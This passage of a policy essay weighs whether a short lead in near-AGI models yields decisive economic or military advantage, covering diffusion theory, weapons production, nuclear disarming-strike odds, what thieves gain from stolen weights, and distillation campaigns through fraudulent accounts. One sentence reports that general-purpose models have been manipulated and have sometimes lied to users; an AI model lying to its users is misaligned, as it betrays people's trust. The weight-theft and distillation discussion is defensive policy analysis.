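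The result is very different at the growth rates Aschenbrenner expects once robots can do physical work. If the leader's economy grew by 30% in a year while the rival's grew by 2%, the rival's would shrink by about a fifth relative to the leader's, so a one-year lead would matter a great deal. Broad economic advantage therefore depends on either growth far outside historical experience or a lead of many years.

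Wider adoption can also outweigh a lead in models. Suppose the leading country uses its models for only half of what they can do, and gains 8% in a decade. A rival that starts a year later but uses equally capable models for everything they can do would gain about 14%.

### When AI speeds up research

The rule for tasks counts only savings on work that people already do. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that this leaves out the most important effect, which is on research and development. It estimates that even a fairly mild change, such as more fields using large amounts of computing to make discoveries, could double the rate of productivity growth.

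Growth economists often model research like this, where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is the amount of research effort and *c* is a constant:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R* ÷ *A*³

More research makes technology grow faster, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that, for the American economy, the research needed to keep technology growing at a constant rate rises with roughly the cube of the level of technology.

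In a hypothetical economy, technology improves by 1% a year and research effort grows just fast enough to sustain that rate. If AI suddenly made research effort ten times as large, technology would be about 50% better after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and eventually a little more than twice as good. If only one country had this increase for the first year, it would finish that year about 8% ahead, ten times the advantage from the half-adopted model in the table.

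This result depends on AI speeding up all of research. If AI did half the work instantly, but people still had to run experiments and clinical trials at the old pace, the pace of research would at most double. Technology would then be only about 8% better after ten years, which is no more than the gain from cheaper tasks. The model also leaves out the time needed to build a factory around a new design, and the chance that a rival reads the paper or copies the product.

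The strongest economic reason to guard a model is therefore its value for research, and its scores on office work are fairly weak evidence of that value.

### The diffusion objection

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve many industries over a long period. He argues that the country that gains the most power is the one that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy, often decades after the invention. He doubts that inventing a technology first makes a country powerful. His account also differs from the usual one, in which a country rises by dominating new industries while they are growing fastest.

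Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States was better at spreading machine-based manufacturing through many industries and became the leading economy. A century later, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it never did because American businesses in general adopted computers faster.

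Ding attributes much of the difference to skills. In his view, a country needs the best laboratory less than it needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to a particular factory or office, and schools and technical standards that help them do it. In separate work, he found that China ranks much higher on measures of innovation than of diffusion, so if his theory is right, American fears about Chinese breakthroughs may be exaggerated.

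Three revolutions are a small sample, and these countries differed in many other ways. The theory also concerns changes over several decades. It gives good reason to doubt that a six-month lead in models will decide which economy is larger in 2050, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen if AI compressed decades of progress into a few years.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of better AI models to arrive gradually. They separate progress in AI methods from building useful products, people's decisions to use them, and the slower changes in organizations and law that make that use productive. Better models directly speed up only the first of these. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because people need to check that a system is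 safe.

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit at first. The large gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory, placing machines to suit the work instead of along a central shaft, and trained workers for the new layout. This took about 40 years. Patwardhan and colleagues also accept that technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread, which is why they offer GDPval as an early indicator.

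Narayanan and Kapoor are also skeptical of figures showing that people have adopted AI at record speed. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user. In the 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

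### Whether AI workers would spread faster

Aschenbrenner agrees that fitting today's models into a business's routines takes a lot of tedious work. But he expects AI to become a "drop-in remote worker", which would join a company as a new employee does, read its documents, and use the same email and software as everyone else, so the company wouldn't have to redesign anything. He thinks such a worker could arrive before businesses have finished adapting to weaker models, so that economic value would jump quite suddenly.

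This argument is reasonable because electricity was a tool that people had to learn to use. A system that could do whole jobs could also do much of the work of adoption, such as moving old records or writing training material. A few founders might even be able to start a competitor staffed mostly by AI, which would force existing companies to adapt or lose customers. Laws would still slow adoption in fields such as medicine, where a person has to hold the license or take the blame.

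No model has yet shown that it can do this. Epoch's failed trials are direct evidence against a drop-in worker today, as is the fact that agents still get four in five freelance projects wrong. Models are learning to ask for missing information, which GDPval didn't require, and this gives Aschenbrenner's view some support. The best model scores almost 80% on a Scale Labs test of that skill.

Current evidence also gives little support to a sudden jump. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that ability mostly rose steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt leaps in particular kinds of work. Economic value could still jump once a model can do the last few tasks in a job, because an employer can then stop paying anyone to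 do that job. But a general-capability threshold based on economic value would have to set a sharp cutoff for abilities that have so far risen smoothly.

The software data come closest to a direct test, because the newest tools work more like employees than the oldest ones do. With autocomplete, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%, so a little over a quarter of the gain reached users. With all three generations of tools, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so about a sixth did. Better tools produced more releases, but a smaller share of the extra work reached users. If whole-job AI can escape the bottleneck, that share should start to rise as agents take over reviewing and releasing code. It may already have started to rise, since Demirer and colleagues' data stop in early 2026, before the best current agents.

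## Testing the claim of broad military advantage

Armed forces gain from a better model only when they turn its output into weapons, plans or supplies that work in a war. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, divides a military revolution into four components: technological change, new military systems, new ways of operating, and changes in organization. A near-AGI model would be the technological change. It could help with the other three, for example by designing equipment or writing training courses, but people would still have to build the equipment and train with it.

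Hazard thresholds already cover hacking and weapons of mass destruction, so a general-capability threshold needs evidence that a model strengthens armed forces in more ordinary ways, such as faster weapons research, better planning, larger numbers of cheap weapons, and stronger industry.

### Faster weapons research

A model could do much of the engineering for a new missile or satellite, including simulations, control software and certification documents. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to estimate what share of costs goes to such work. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work take another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes mostly to manufacturing and launches. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of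 developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

Those shares alone don't produce a tenfold saving. If AI did all of the research and administration for free and manufacturing cost the same as before, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, manufacturing costs would also have to fall by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect large savings in manufacturing too. It includes a lot of office work, and a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold saving still looks optimistic.

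In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that time is harder to save than money. He imagines that AGI has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. Someone must still build the factories and settle a thousand small production questions, and the military must settle thousands more before its units can use the swarm. People in different parts of an organization have different goals and information, and a better design doesn't settle their disagreements.

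The F-35 fighter illustrates how long a complex weapon can take to reach combat. The Pentagon chose the design in 2001, the first F-35 flew in 2006, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Even if AI had instantly done all the work before the first flight, more than eight years would have remained. AI would have shortened that period too, because faulty software caused some of the delays, but flight tests, assembly lines and pilot training would still have taken time. A small drone can go from design to combat much faster.

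### Intelligence and planning

New software reaches armed forces sooner than new aircraft do. Elbaum (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that publicly released frontier models already underpin Pentagon systems. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system had to build courses of action, the alternative plans that a military staff puts before its commander. Building such plans is ordinary skilled office work, so a model's general ability should help with it.

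An air force could install a new model within months, but the model would need good data and people who know when to trust it. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, recommend more computing power, hardened networks, AI education for officers and continual experiments. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, studied the data, processes and policies that the US Air Force needs to interpret intelligence with AI, and set out a ten-year plan. Commanders also have reason to be cautious. Foreign Policy (2026) warned that general-purpose models fail in unfamiliar ways, can be hacked and manipulated, and have sometimes lied to their users.

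James Lacey argues in Small Wars Journal that the United States already has most of the data it needs to train AI for war, in its recorded exercises, tests and thousands of simulations, and that a war-fighting AGI might arrive before Christmas 2026. But those records mainly show how American units behave in training, and reveal much less about how Chinese units would fight in a major war, which nobody has seen. Fearon points out that without real test data, it is very hard to tell whether an AI's military forecasts are better than a person's.

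The enemy will also use AI to mislead. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND study, breaks warfare into basic contests, one of which is hiding versus finding. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the researchers expect AI to help the hiding side. It could direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead.

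Part of their argument is that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This is weaker than it sounds, because computers often find good enough answers to NP-hard problems. Missing information is a bigger obstacle, since even a superintelligence can't examine a photograph that no satellite took. American officials quoted in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) also expect AI to make it harder to see what is going on.

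RAND's researchers reach a similar conclusion about command. They don't expect a single AI general to direct everything, because frontline units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't. AI could make both better at their jobs without removing the need to divide decisions between them.

This suggests that a better model would help most against an enemy with no comparable AI. An enemy whose model was six months older could still run decoys and check its own plans. Elbaum adds that rivals can copy the abilities of the public models through distillation, without breaking into any Pentagon system.

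Good planning also can't make a bad strategy work. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026), the defense analyst John Arquilla argues that strategic air power failed in the war on Iran even with AI's help. This shows that a side with advanced AI can still fall short of its aims, though Arquilla sees it as one of many failures of strategic bombing, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

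### Cheap weapons in large numbers

RAND's researchers also compare a small number of excellent weapons with a large number of adequate ones. They use the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War:

fighting strength = quality × number²

Quality here means how fast one aircraft can destroy enemy aircraft. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

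In their example, 300 advanced fighters meet 950 simpler drones. Each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone, so the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones win because their strength is 950², or 902,500. If both sides fought to the end, about 300 drones would survive, and the fighters would have shot down only a little over two drones for each fighter lost.

The researchers suggest that the largest advantage in quality one advanced country can expect over another is about nine to one, roughly the advantage the German Me 262 jet had over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945. They also estimate that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. A country could therefore buy 4.7 times as many of the robotic aircraft for the same money, enough under the square law to overcome a 22-to-1 disadvantage in quality.

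The law assumes that every aircraft can reach the battle and find a target. Cheap drones often have short range, need somewhere to launch from, and may lose contact with their operators when the enemy jams their radios. Autonomy solves the jamming problem and removes the need for a pilot, who takes years to train. But the software has to run on a small computer inside the drone. A near-AGI model could help engineers write that software, and the drone could then fly without the model.

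Manufacturing takes longer to scale up. Ukraine needed about two years of full-scale war before it was building more than a million drones a year, and those were small and simple. The United States has a particular difficulty because small military drones use technology developed for hobbyists, and the Chinese company DJI dominates that market. American-made drones cost much more and often still contain Chinese parts. A country with somewhat weaker models and many more factories might gain more from autonomy than the country with the best model.

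Large numbers of cheap weapons may also help defenders more than attackers. Fearon expects this on land, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors can find them and more accurate weapons can hit them. If he is right, AI would make it harder to conquer territory, even for the country that is ahead in AI.

### Industry, and the precedent of electricity

Better models could also strengthen an armed force indirectly, by making the economy behind it more productive. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied electricity as a precedent. They traced its military uses from the 19th century to the end of the First World War through engineering journals, naval officers' writings, and later histories. They also compared electricity with the submarine, which armed forces adopted in the same period but which had far fewer uses. This let them separate the effects of a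 general-purpose technology from those of the politics and military habits of the time.

Electricity improved many military capabilities. The French used searchlights to watch the Prussian army besieging Paris, and an efficient telegraph service helped Prussia mobilize quickly in 1870. By 1914, about half the ships in Britain's battle fleet could each aim and fire their guns from one central position. During the First World War, British radio intelligence broke German ciphers and tracked German submarines. Electricity also made factories more productive, so they could turn out more weapons.

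These changes took decades. Inventors produced the first practical dynamos in the 1870s, and Ding and Dafoe date the end of the military transformation to the Second World War. Being first with one device wasn't enough either. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from taking full advantage of them. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

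Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favors armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Other scholars, including Horowitz, had suggested that commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between leading armed forces and the rest. Electricity is only one case, and its 70-year timeline is probably a poor forecast for AI, since AI models can be copied much faster than power stations can be built. But armed forces will need chips, engineers and factories to use AI widely, and these take years to build up.

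A rough calculation shows why production matters more than money. The Brennan Center puts the Pentagon's 2026 budget at $1 trillion. Suppose AI eventually saved 8% of that, matching the ten-year economic gain from a half-adopted near-AGI model. The $80 billion would pay for 1,000 F-35s a year, but the manufacturer delivers fewer than 200 in a good year. Fearon thinks AGI's most important military effect may be to make some country's defense industry far more efficient. He also thinks this depends more on the country's government and society than on the model.

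### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

None of these routes turns a few months' lead in models into a decisive advantage. Iraq, the defeated country in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison, had no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear power, the leading country would need a way to avoid retaliation, and Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would provide one.

North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy by comparison, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers. Between nuclear powers, each side can also put pressure on the other by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still do this, and if its survival is at stake, it may accept more risk than a stronger attacker will.

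To change this, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop every weapon that survived. If the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 13%. Even at 99.9% for each, the chance of missing at least one is nearly one in five. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a single mistake about where submarines are could leave dozens of weapons intact. Nobody can rehearse the strike under real conditions, so there would be little evidence to support an AI's prediction that it would succeed.

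The rival can also make the problem harder. Fearon suggests using decoys and mobile launchers, and isolating nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. A country facing a perfect missile shield could deliver weapons some other way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defenses.

Pimpale has the best reply to this. He argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive, but that AI could lower the cost. Radar satellites might find moving submarines by their wakes, satellites with lasers might find stationary ones within 200 meters of the surface, and underwater drones could then follow them. The radar satellites could also find mobile launchers. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any surviving missiles. The rival could add decoys and launchers, as Fearon says, but without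 equally good AI it might pay more for each one than the attacker pays to defeat it.

Pimpale's own figures leave some doubt about this. In his example, an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, which makes missile defense uneconomic. The tenfold saving he forecasts would only lower the interceptor's price to that of the missile. To give the defense a clear advantage, he assumes a $100,000 interceptor, which is a hundredfold saving. Interceptors in orbit also spend most of their time over the wrong part of the world, so stopping each missile would take many of them.

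Even if he is right about costs, a strike of this kind needs a long lead. A simple formula gives the time during which the attacker has a working system and the defender has no answer to it:

window = lead in models + defender's building time − attacker's building time

Each country's building time starts when it gets the model. Suppose the lead is six months, the attacker takes five years to build the satellites and interceptors, and the defender takes two years to build enough decoys and new launchers. The defender then finishes two and a half years before the attacker. The attacker would need a lead of more than three years to have any window. A defender that saw the satellites going up would probably start earlier, although its countermeasures would then cost more. Pimpale is writing about the mid-2030s and a large gap in AI, so his argument gives little support to the idea that a lead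 of months could be decisive.

A cyberattack is different because almost nothing has to be built. If a model could find a way to disable an enemy's communications in a week, and the enemy needed six months to get an equally good model and find the same flaws, the attacker would have nearly six months to use them. Fearon accepts that such a one-sided ability could greatly help conventional forces for a short time, though he doesn't know whether it is realistic. It could matter in the first days of a war over Taiwan. But a hazard threshold for hacking should cover this kind of danger, and testers can measure hacking directly.

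A lead can also be dangerous if other countries wrongly think it is decisive. In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and that fear of a disarming strike could lead a country to attack first. Pimpale expects nuclear powers to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching as soon as they detect an attack, long before anyone finishes the satellites. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the idea that superintelligence could open a window for a disarming strike as an example of hype, but the idea could do some harm even if it is wrong.

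War games could show how officials might act under that fear. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research group CNAS, recommends a game about the circumstances in which the American government might try to block China's progress toward AGI, and how it might do so. Such a game would be much less useful for judging whether AGI gives a decisive advantage, because its designers have to decide beforehand what the technology can do.

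### Adoption before AGI

In September 2025, Horowitz and Kahn argued in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* that the United States was too focused on reaching AGI first. They opened with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman comparing the work on GPT-5 to the Manhattan Project. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) summarized their argument as the view that America needs to emphasize practical uses of AI, because China has been making steady improvements and adopting the technology widely, especially in robotics.

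The evidence mostly supports the four routes. Collecting data, training officers and building production lines take the longest, and a country can start on all three with the models it already has. If it waits for AGI, a rival with an older model may spend that time reorganizing its forces.

The best answer is that a country can both race to AGI and adopt the AI it already has. AI companies pay for much of the race, while the Pentagon pays to adopt the results, so more of one needn't mean less of the other. The frontier models that Pentagon systems already rely on also came out of that race. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes five races between the United States and China, the first of which is the race to AGI. It gives the United States a narrow lead in that race and a much weaker position in the other four. CNAS similarly recommends balancing near-term and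 long-term bets on AI, and points out that a country with AGI would still have to find uses for it that are worth the cost.

Horowitz and Kahn could still be wrong if AGI makes adoption much faster. A model that could clean up old data, write training courses and redesign supply systems might let its owner overtake a rival that had spent years adapting to weaker models. Armed forces would still need time to build equipment and practice with it, but less than they need now. No model has yet done this work for an armed force or become a drop-in worker for a company.

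If adoption decides who benefits, officials need to know how far their rivals have adopted AI, which is hard to find out. RAND (2026) studied publications and statements from China's armed forces, which see AI as central to matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. Those sources reveal more about plans and the problems Chinese officers admit to than about what units can do. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far China's forces have integrated AI. Officials can compare American and Chinese models on public tests within days of their release, but those tests don't measure how well each military uses AI, which seems to matter more in war than having the better model.

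## Estimating what a thief would gain from the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a working model, but only part of what makes it valuable to the owner. A rough estimate of the gain multiplies three quantities:

thief's gain ≈ copies it can run × improvement over its next best model × time the improvement lasts

The thief's next best model matters because almost every thief would already have one. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, and China also has strong closed models. For a country like China, theft would improve an existing AI workforce, running on the same chips, rather than create a new one.

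### What the file contains and what it leaves out

With the weights and enough chips, a thief can run the model around the clock without anyone monitoring its use. The thief can also train the model further on their own data, such as weapons manuals or intercepted messages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the weights also reveal some of the methods behind the model.

The file doesn't include the software that splits a model across many chips and schedules its work, and this software is hard to move between types of chip. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the problem on Huawei's Ascend chips, a Chinese alternative to NVIDIA's. vLLM, a program for serving language models, runs on Ascend through a separate plugin that rewrites or overrides large parts of the original, and it has only some of the features of the NVIDIA version.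 These problems occur with published models, which outside engineers can discuss openly, whereas a thief would have to adapt a secret model without the owner's help.

The owner also has tools that let the model work as an agent and staff who know how to get good results from it. A capable state could probably develop its own equivalents of all this within months, so lacking them would mostly delay the thief. Chips and the knowledge needed to train the next model are harder to acquire.

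### The recipe for the next model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the parts of this recipe algorithmic insights. Some improve the main training run, some improve the model after that run, and some make a finished model cheaper to run or more capable when it runs. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole that idea before it was published could have improved every model they trained from then on.

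Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain a year. A thief with a tenth of the owner's computing power and methods a year out of date would effectively be 30 times behind in training a new model. Stealing the methods would cut this gap to tenfold, but stealing the weights would narrow it only as far as they reveal the methods.

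That benefit can last anywhere from weeks to years, depending on the insight. Rivals often work out a method once they know it exists. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

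Developers with good methods still need computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

### How many copies the thief could run

Each working copy of a model has to produce a certain number of tokens per second, so the number of copies a thief can run at once is:

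copies = accelerators × tokens per second per accelerator ÷ tokens per second per copy

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 AI chips can produce about 400,000 tokens per second running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights. That is about 5,560 tokens per second per chip. If each copy of the model generates 35 tokens per second, one chip can run about 159 copies, and 10,000 chips can run about 1.6 million.

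This estimate is for short requests. An agent partway through a long task must process far more text for each token it writes. With 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, Epoch's estimates imply only about 150 tokens per second per chip, enough for four copies.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that one Huawei chip can generate 974 tokens per second while handling 24 requests at once, not counting the work of reading the input. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduces a test that replays real coding jobs and counts how many agents a system can support at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports that, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second, each of its GB300 chips supports 57.5 agents on this test and each of its older H200s supports 1.4.

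| Chip and type of work | Copies per accelerator | With 10,000 accelerators | With 1 million accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB200, short requests | 159 | 1.6 million | 159 million |
| NVIDIA GB200 and GB300, very long requests | 4.2 | 42,000 | 4.2 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, output only | 24 | 240,000 | 24 million |
| NVIDIA GB300, coding agents | 57.5 | 575,000 | 57.5 million |
| NVIDIA H200, coding agents | 1.4 | 14,000 | 1.4 million |

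With the same chips and the same work, a thief with a million accelerators can run 100 times as many copies of the model as one with 10,000. The type of chip matters almost as much as the number. A thief with 10,000 GB300s could run about 40% as many coding agents as one with a million H200s. The true difference between the chips is probably smaller, because NVIDIA tuned the software for the GB300 test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test itself.

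All of these figures may be too high for a near-AGI model. Epoch thinks GPT-5.5 is already considerably larger than Kimi K2.6. If a stolen model needed ten times as much compute per token, 10,000 H200s would run only 1,400 agents.

Even the smaller numbers of copies could be useful to a government. A copy that runs continuously works 168 hours a week, so 14,000 copies work as many hours as about 59,000 full-time employees. That might be more analysts or hackers than an intelligence agency could use, but it would add very little to an economy with hundreds of millions of workers. A thief with few chips could therefore gain much of a model's value for espionage but very little of its broad economic value.

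A million accelerators is a lot even for a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's $35 billion data center at New Carlisle has computing power equivalent to roughly 700,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Chinese developers have much less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the better-known Chinese developers, combined. A state could pool the chips of all its companies to run a stolen model, but this would displace other uses of those chips.

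The thief's share will also shrink if it can't buy new chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the owner's capacity grew at that rate and the thief's stayed the same, a thief that began with 10% of the owner's capacity would have about 2% a year later.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

The advantage from a stolen model shrinks as its owner replaces it and other developers catch up. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a thief who made no improvements would be about seven points behind the frontier after six months, which is close to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

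The second comparison is with the models the thief could have had without stealing. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. At the usual pace, eight points would take nearly seven months. The two figures differ because progress comes in jumps, so open models can be only a few months behind an older closed model while a new one is already well ahead.

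The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking, as of October 2026, and about seven months for visual and spatial reasoning. A reasonable current range is four to seven months, though that may change. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) called the two months before its publication in August a breakout period for open models. It said the latest ones can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. But the gap would grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, and Epoch sees signs that Alibaba is moving in that direction.

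The relevant lag depends on which model the thief could use without stealing one. For North Korea that is probably an open-weight model, while for China it is the best Chinese model, open or closed. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The thief's gain also depends on when the theft happens. Suppose a thief copies a model three months before its release and takes two months to get it running. If open models catch up four months after the release, the thief has a better model than any it could download for five months. If this advantage shrinks steadily to zero, it averages half its starting size over that period. A thief that copies the same model on release day has the advantage for two months.

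The results of a thief's work in those months can stay useful for much longer. A list of flaws in an enemy's software is useful until someone fixes them, and a better missile design remains useful after a new AI model comes out. The decline in the weights' value is therefore a stronger argument against guarding old models than new ones.

### A stolen AI researcher

The worst case in Situational Awareness is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. It would remove one of the thief's main shortages, because it could rediscover the missing methods and write the missing software. The stolen model would also stay valuable for longer, because the thief could use it to build its successor.

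The thief would still need chips, both to run copies of the artificial researcher and to test its ideas. Epoch reports that AI companies already use most of their computing power for experiments. Chips running the researcher can't run experiments at the same time. The model's owner faces the same tradeoff but has far more chips.

Suppose the speed of research grows with the square root of the computing used, so that 100 times as much computing makes research ten times as fast. A thief with a tenth of the owner's computing would work about a third as fast as the owner. If both started from the same model on the same day, and the owner built its successor in four months, the thief would need almost 13. The theft would erase the owner's old lead, but the owner would gain a new one of nearly nine months. If the thief's government pooled enough chips to reach a third of the owner's computing,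 the thief would need seven months, and the owner's new lead would be only three months.

The square root is a guess, and the result assumes that the owner continues at full speed. Aschenbrenner expects China to be less cautious. If the American developer spent six months checking that its next model was safe and the thief skipped those checks, the thief could catch up or get ahead. Three months may also come to represent much more progress than it does now. If AI made research ten times as fast, three months would bring two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

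There is already some evidence that owners will devote a lot of computing to this work. Epoch found that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers used was recently doubling about every month. A thief would have to match that spending to get the same help.

This case gives the best reason to guard weights very strongly, even against a rival with fewer chips. But it applies to a model that can take over most of a research team's work, and has little bearing on one that is merely useful in many offices.

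### Distillation as a partial substitute

Distillation gives a rival part of a model's ability far more cheaply than an SL5-sized spying operation would. In 2026 American companies and officials claimed it was happening on a huge scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

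In their warning that month, the NSA, FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

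China's commerce ministry rejected the US claims about distillation, and a spokesperson called it a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that some independent researchers saw no good evidence for the US claims about Kimi K3, and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

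The evidence that Chinese companies collected a lot of data is fairly strong. Their accusers compete with them, but give specific counts of accounts and exchanges, and three agencies support the general charge. It is far less clear how much the data improved the Chinese companies' models, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured this.

Epoch's best guess is that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad ability with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. Smaller distilled models are weaker. R1 scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics test, while the versions DeepSeek distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion weights and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere. Developers usually still need large-scale training by trial and error to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

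Companies can make distillation harder but may not be able to prevent it. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, it collected about 151 billion. A 90% cut would leave 15 billion, more than the roughly 4 billion that Epoch notes are enough to distill R1, while a 99% cut would leave 1.5 billion. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, is more optimistic, arguing in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves.

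Stealing the weights would remove these obstacles, because a thief could query its own copy of the model as much as it liked and see all of the model's reasoning. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. At the speed measured in Huawei's test, 10,000 Huawei chips could generate that many tokens in about three hours.

A threshold that guards only the weights leaves a large gap once a model is on sale. Even if the company has state-grade security around the weights, rivals could copy part of the model's ability by training on answers they collect through ordinary accounts. If the purpose is to protect a national lead, the rule also has to cover who can query the model, how much they can collect and whether they can see its reasoning. Weight security protects the most when a company keeps a model to itself, as with an automated researcher that only its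 developer uses, because outsiders then have no answers to train on.

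## Defining near-human-level capability and measuring it by performance

A developer has to know which of its weights are most valuable before it can give them the strongest protection. Strategy writers in 2024 mostly used the term AGI to identify them. In their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the term can't serve this purpose, because nobody will be able to tell when AGI has arrived and nothing much will happen when it does.

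### The objection that AGI has no threshold

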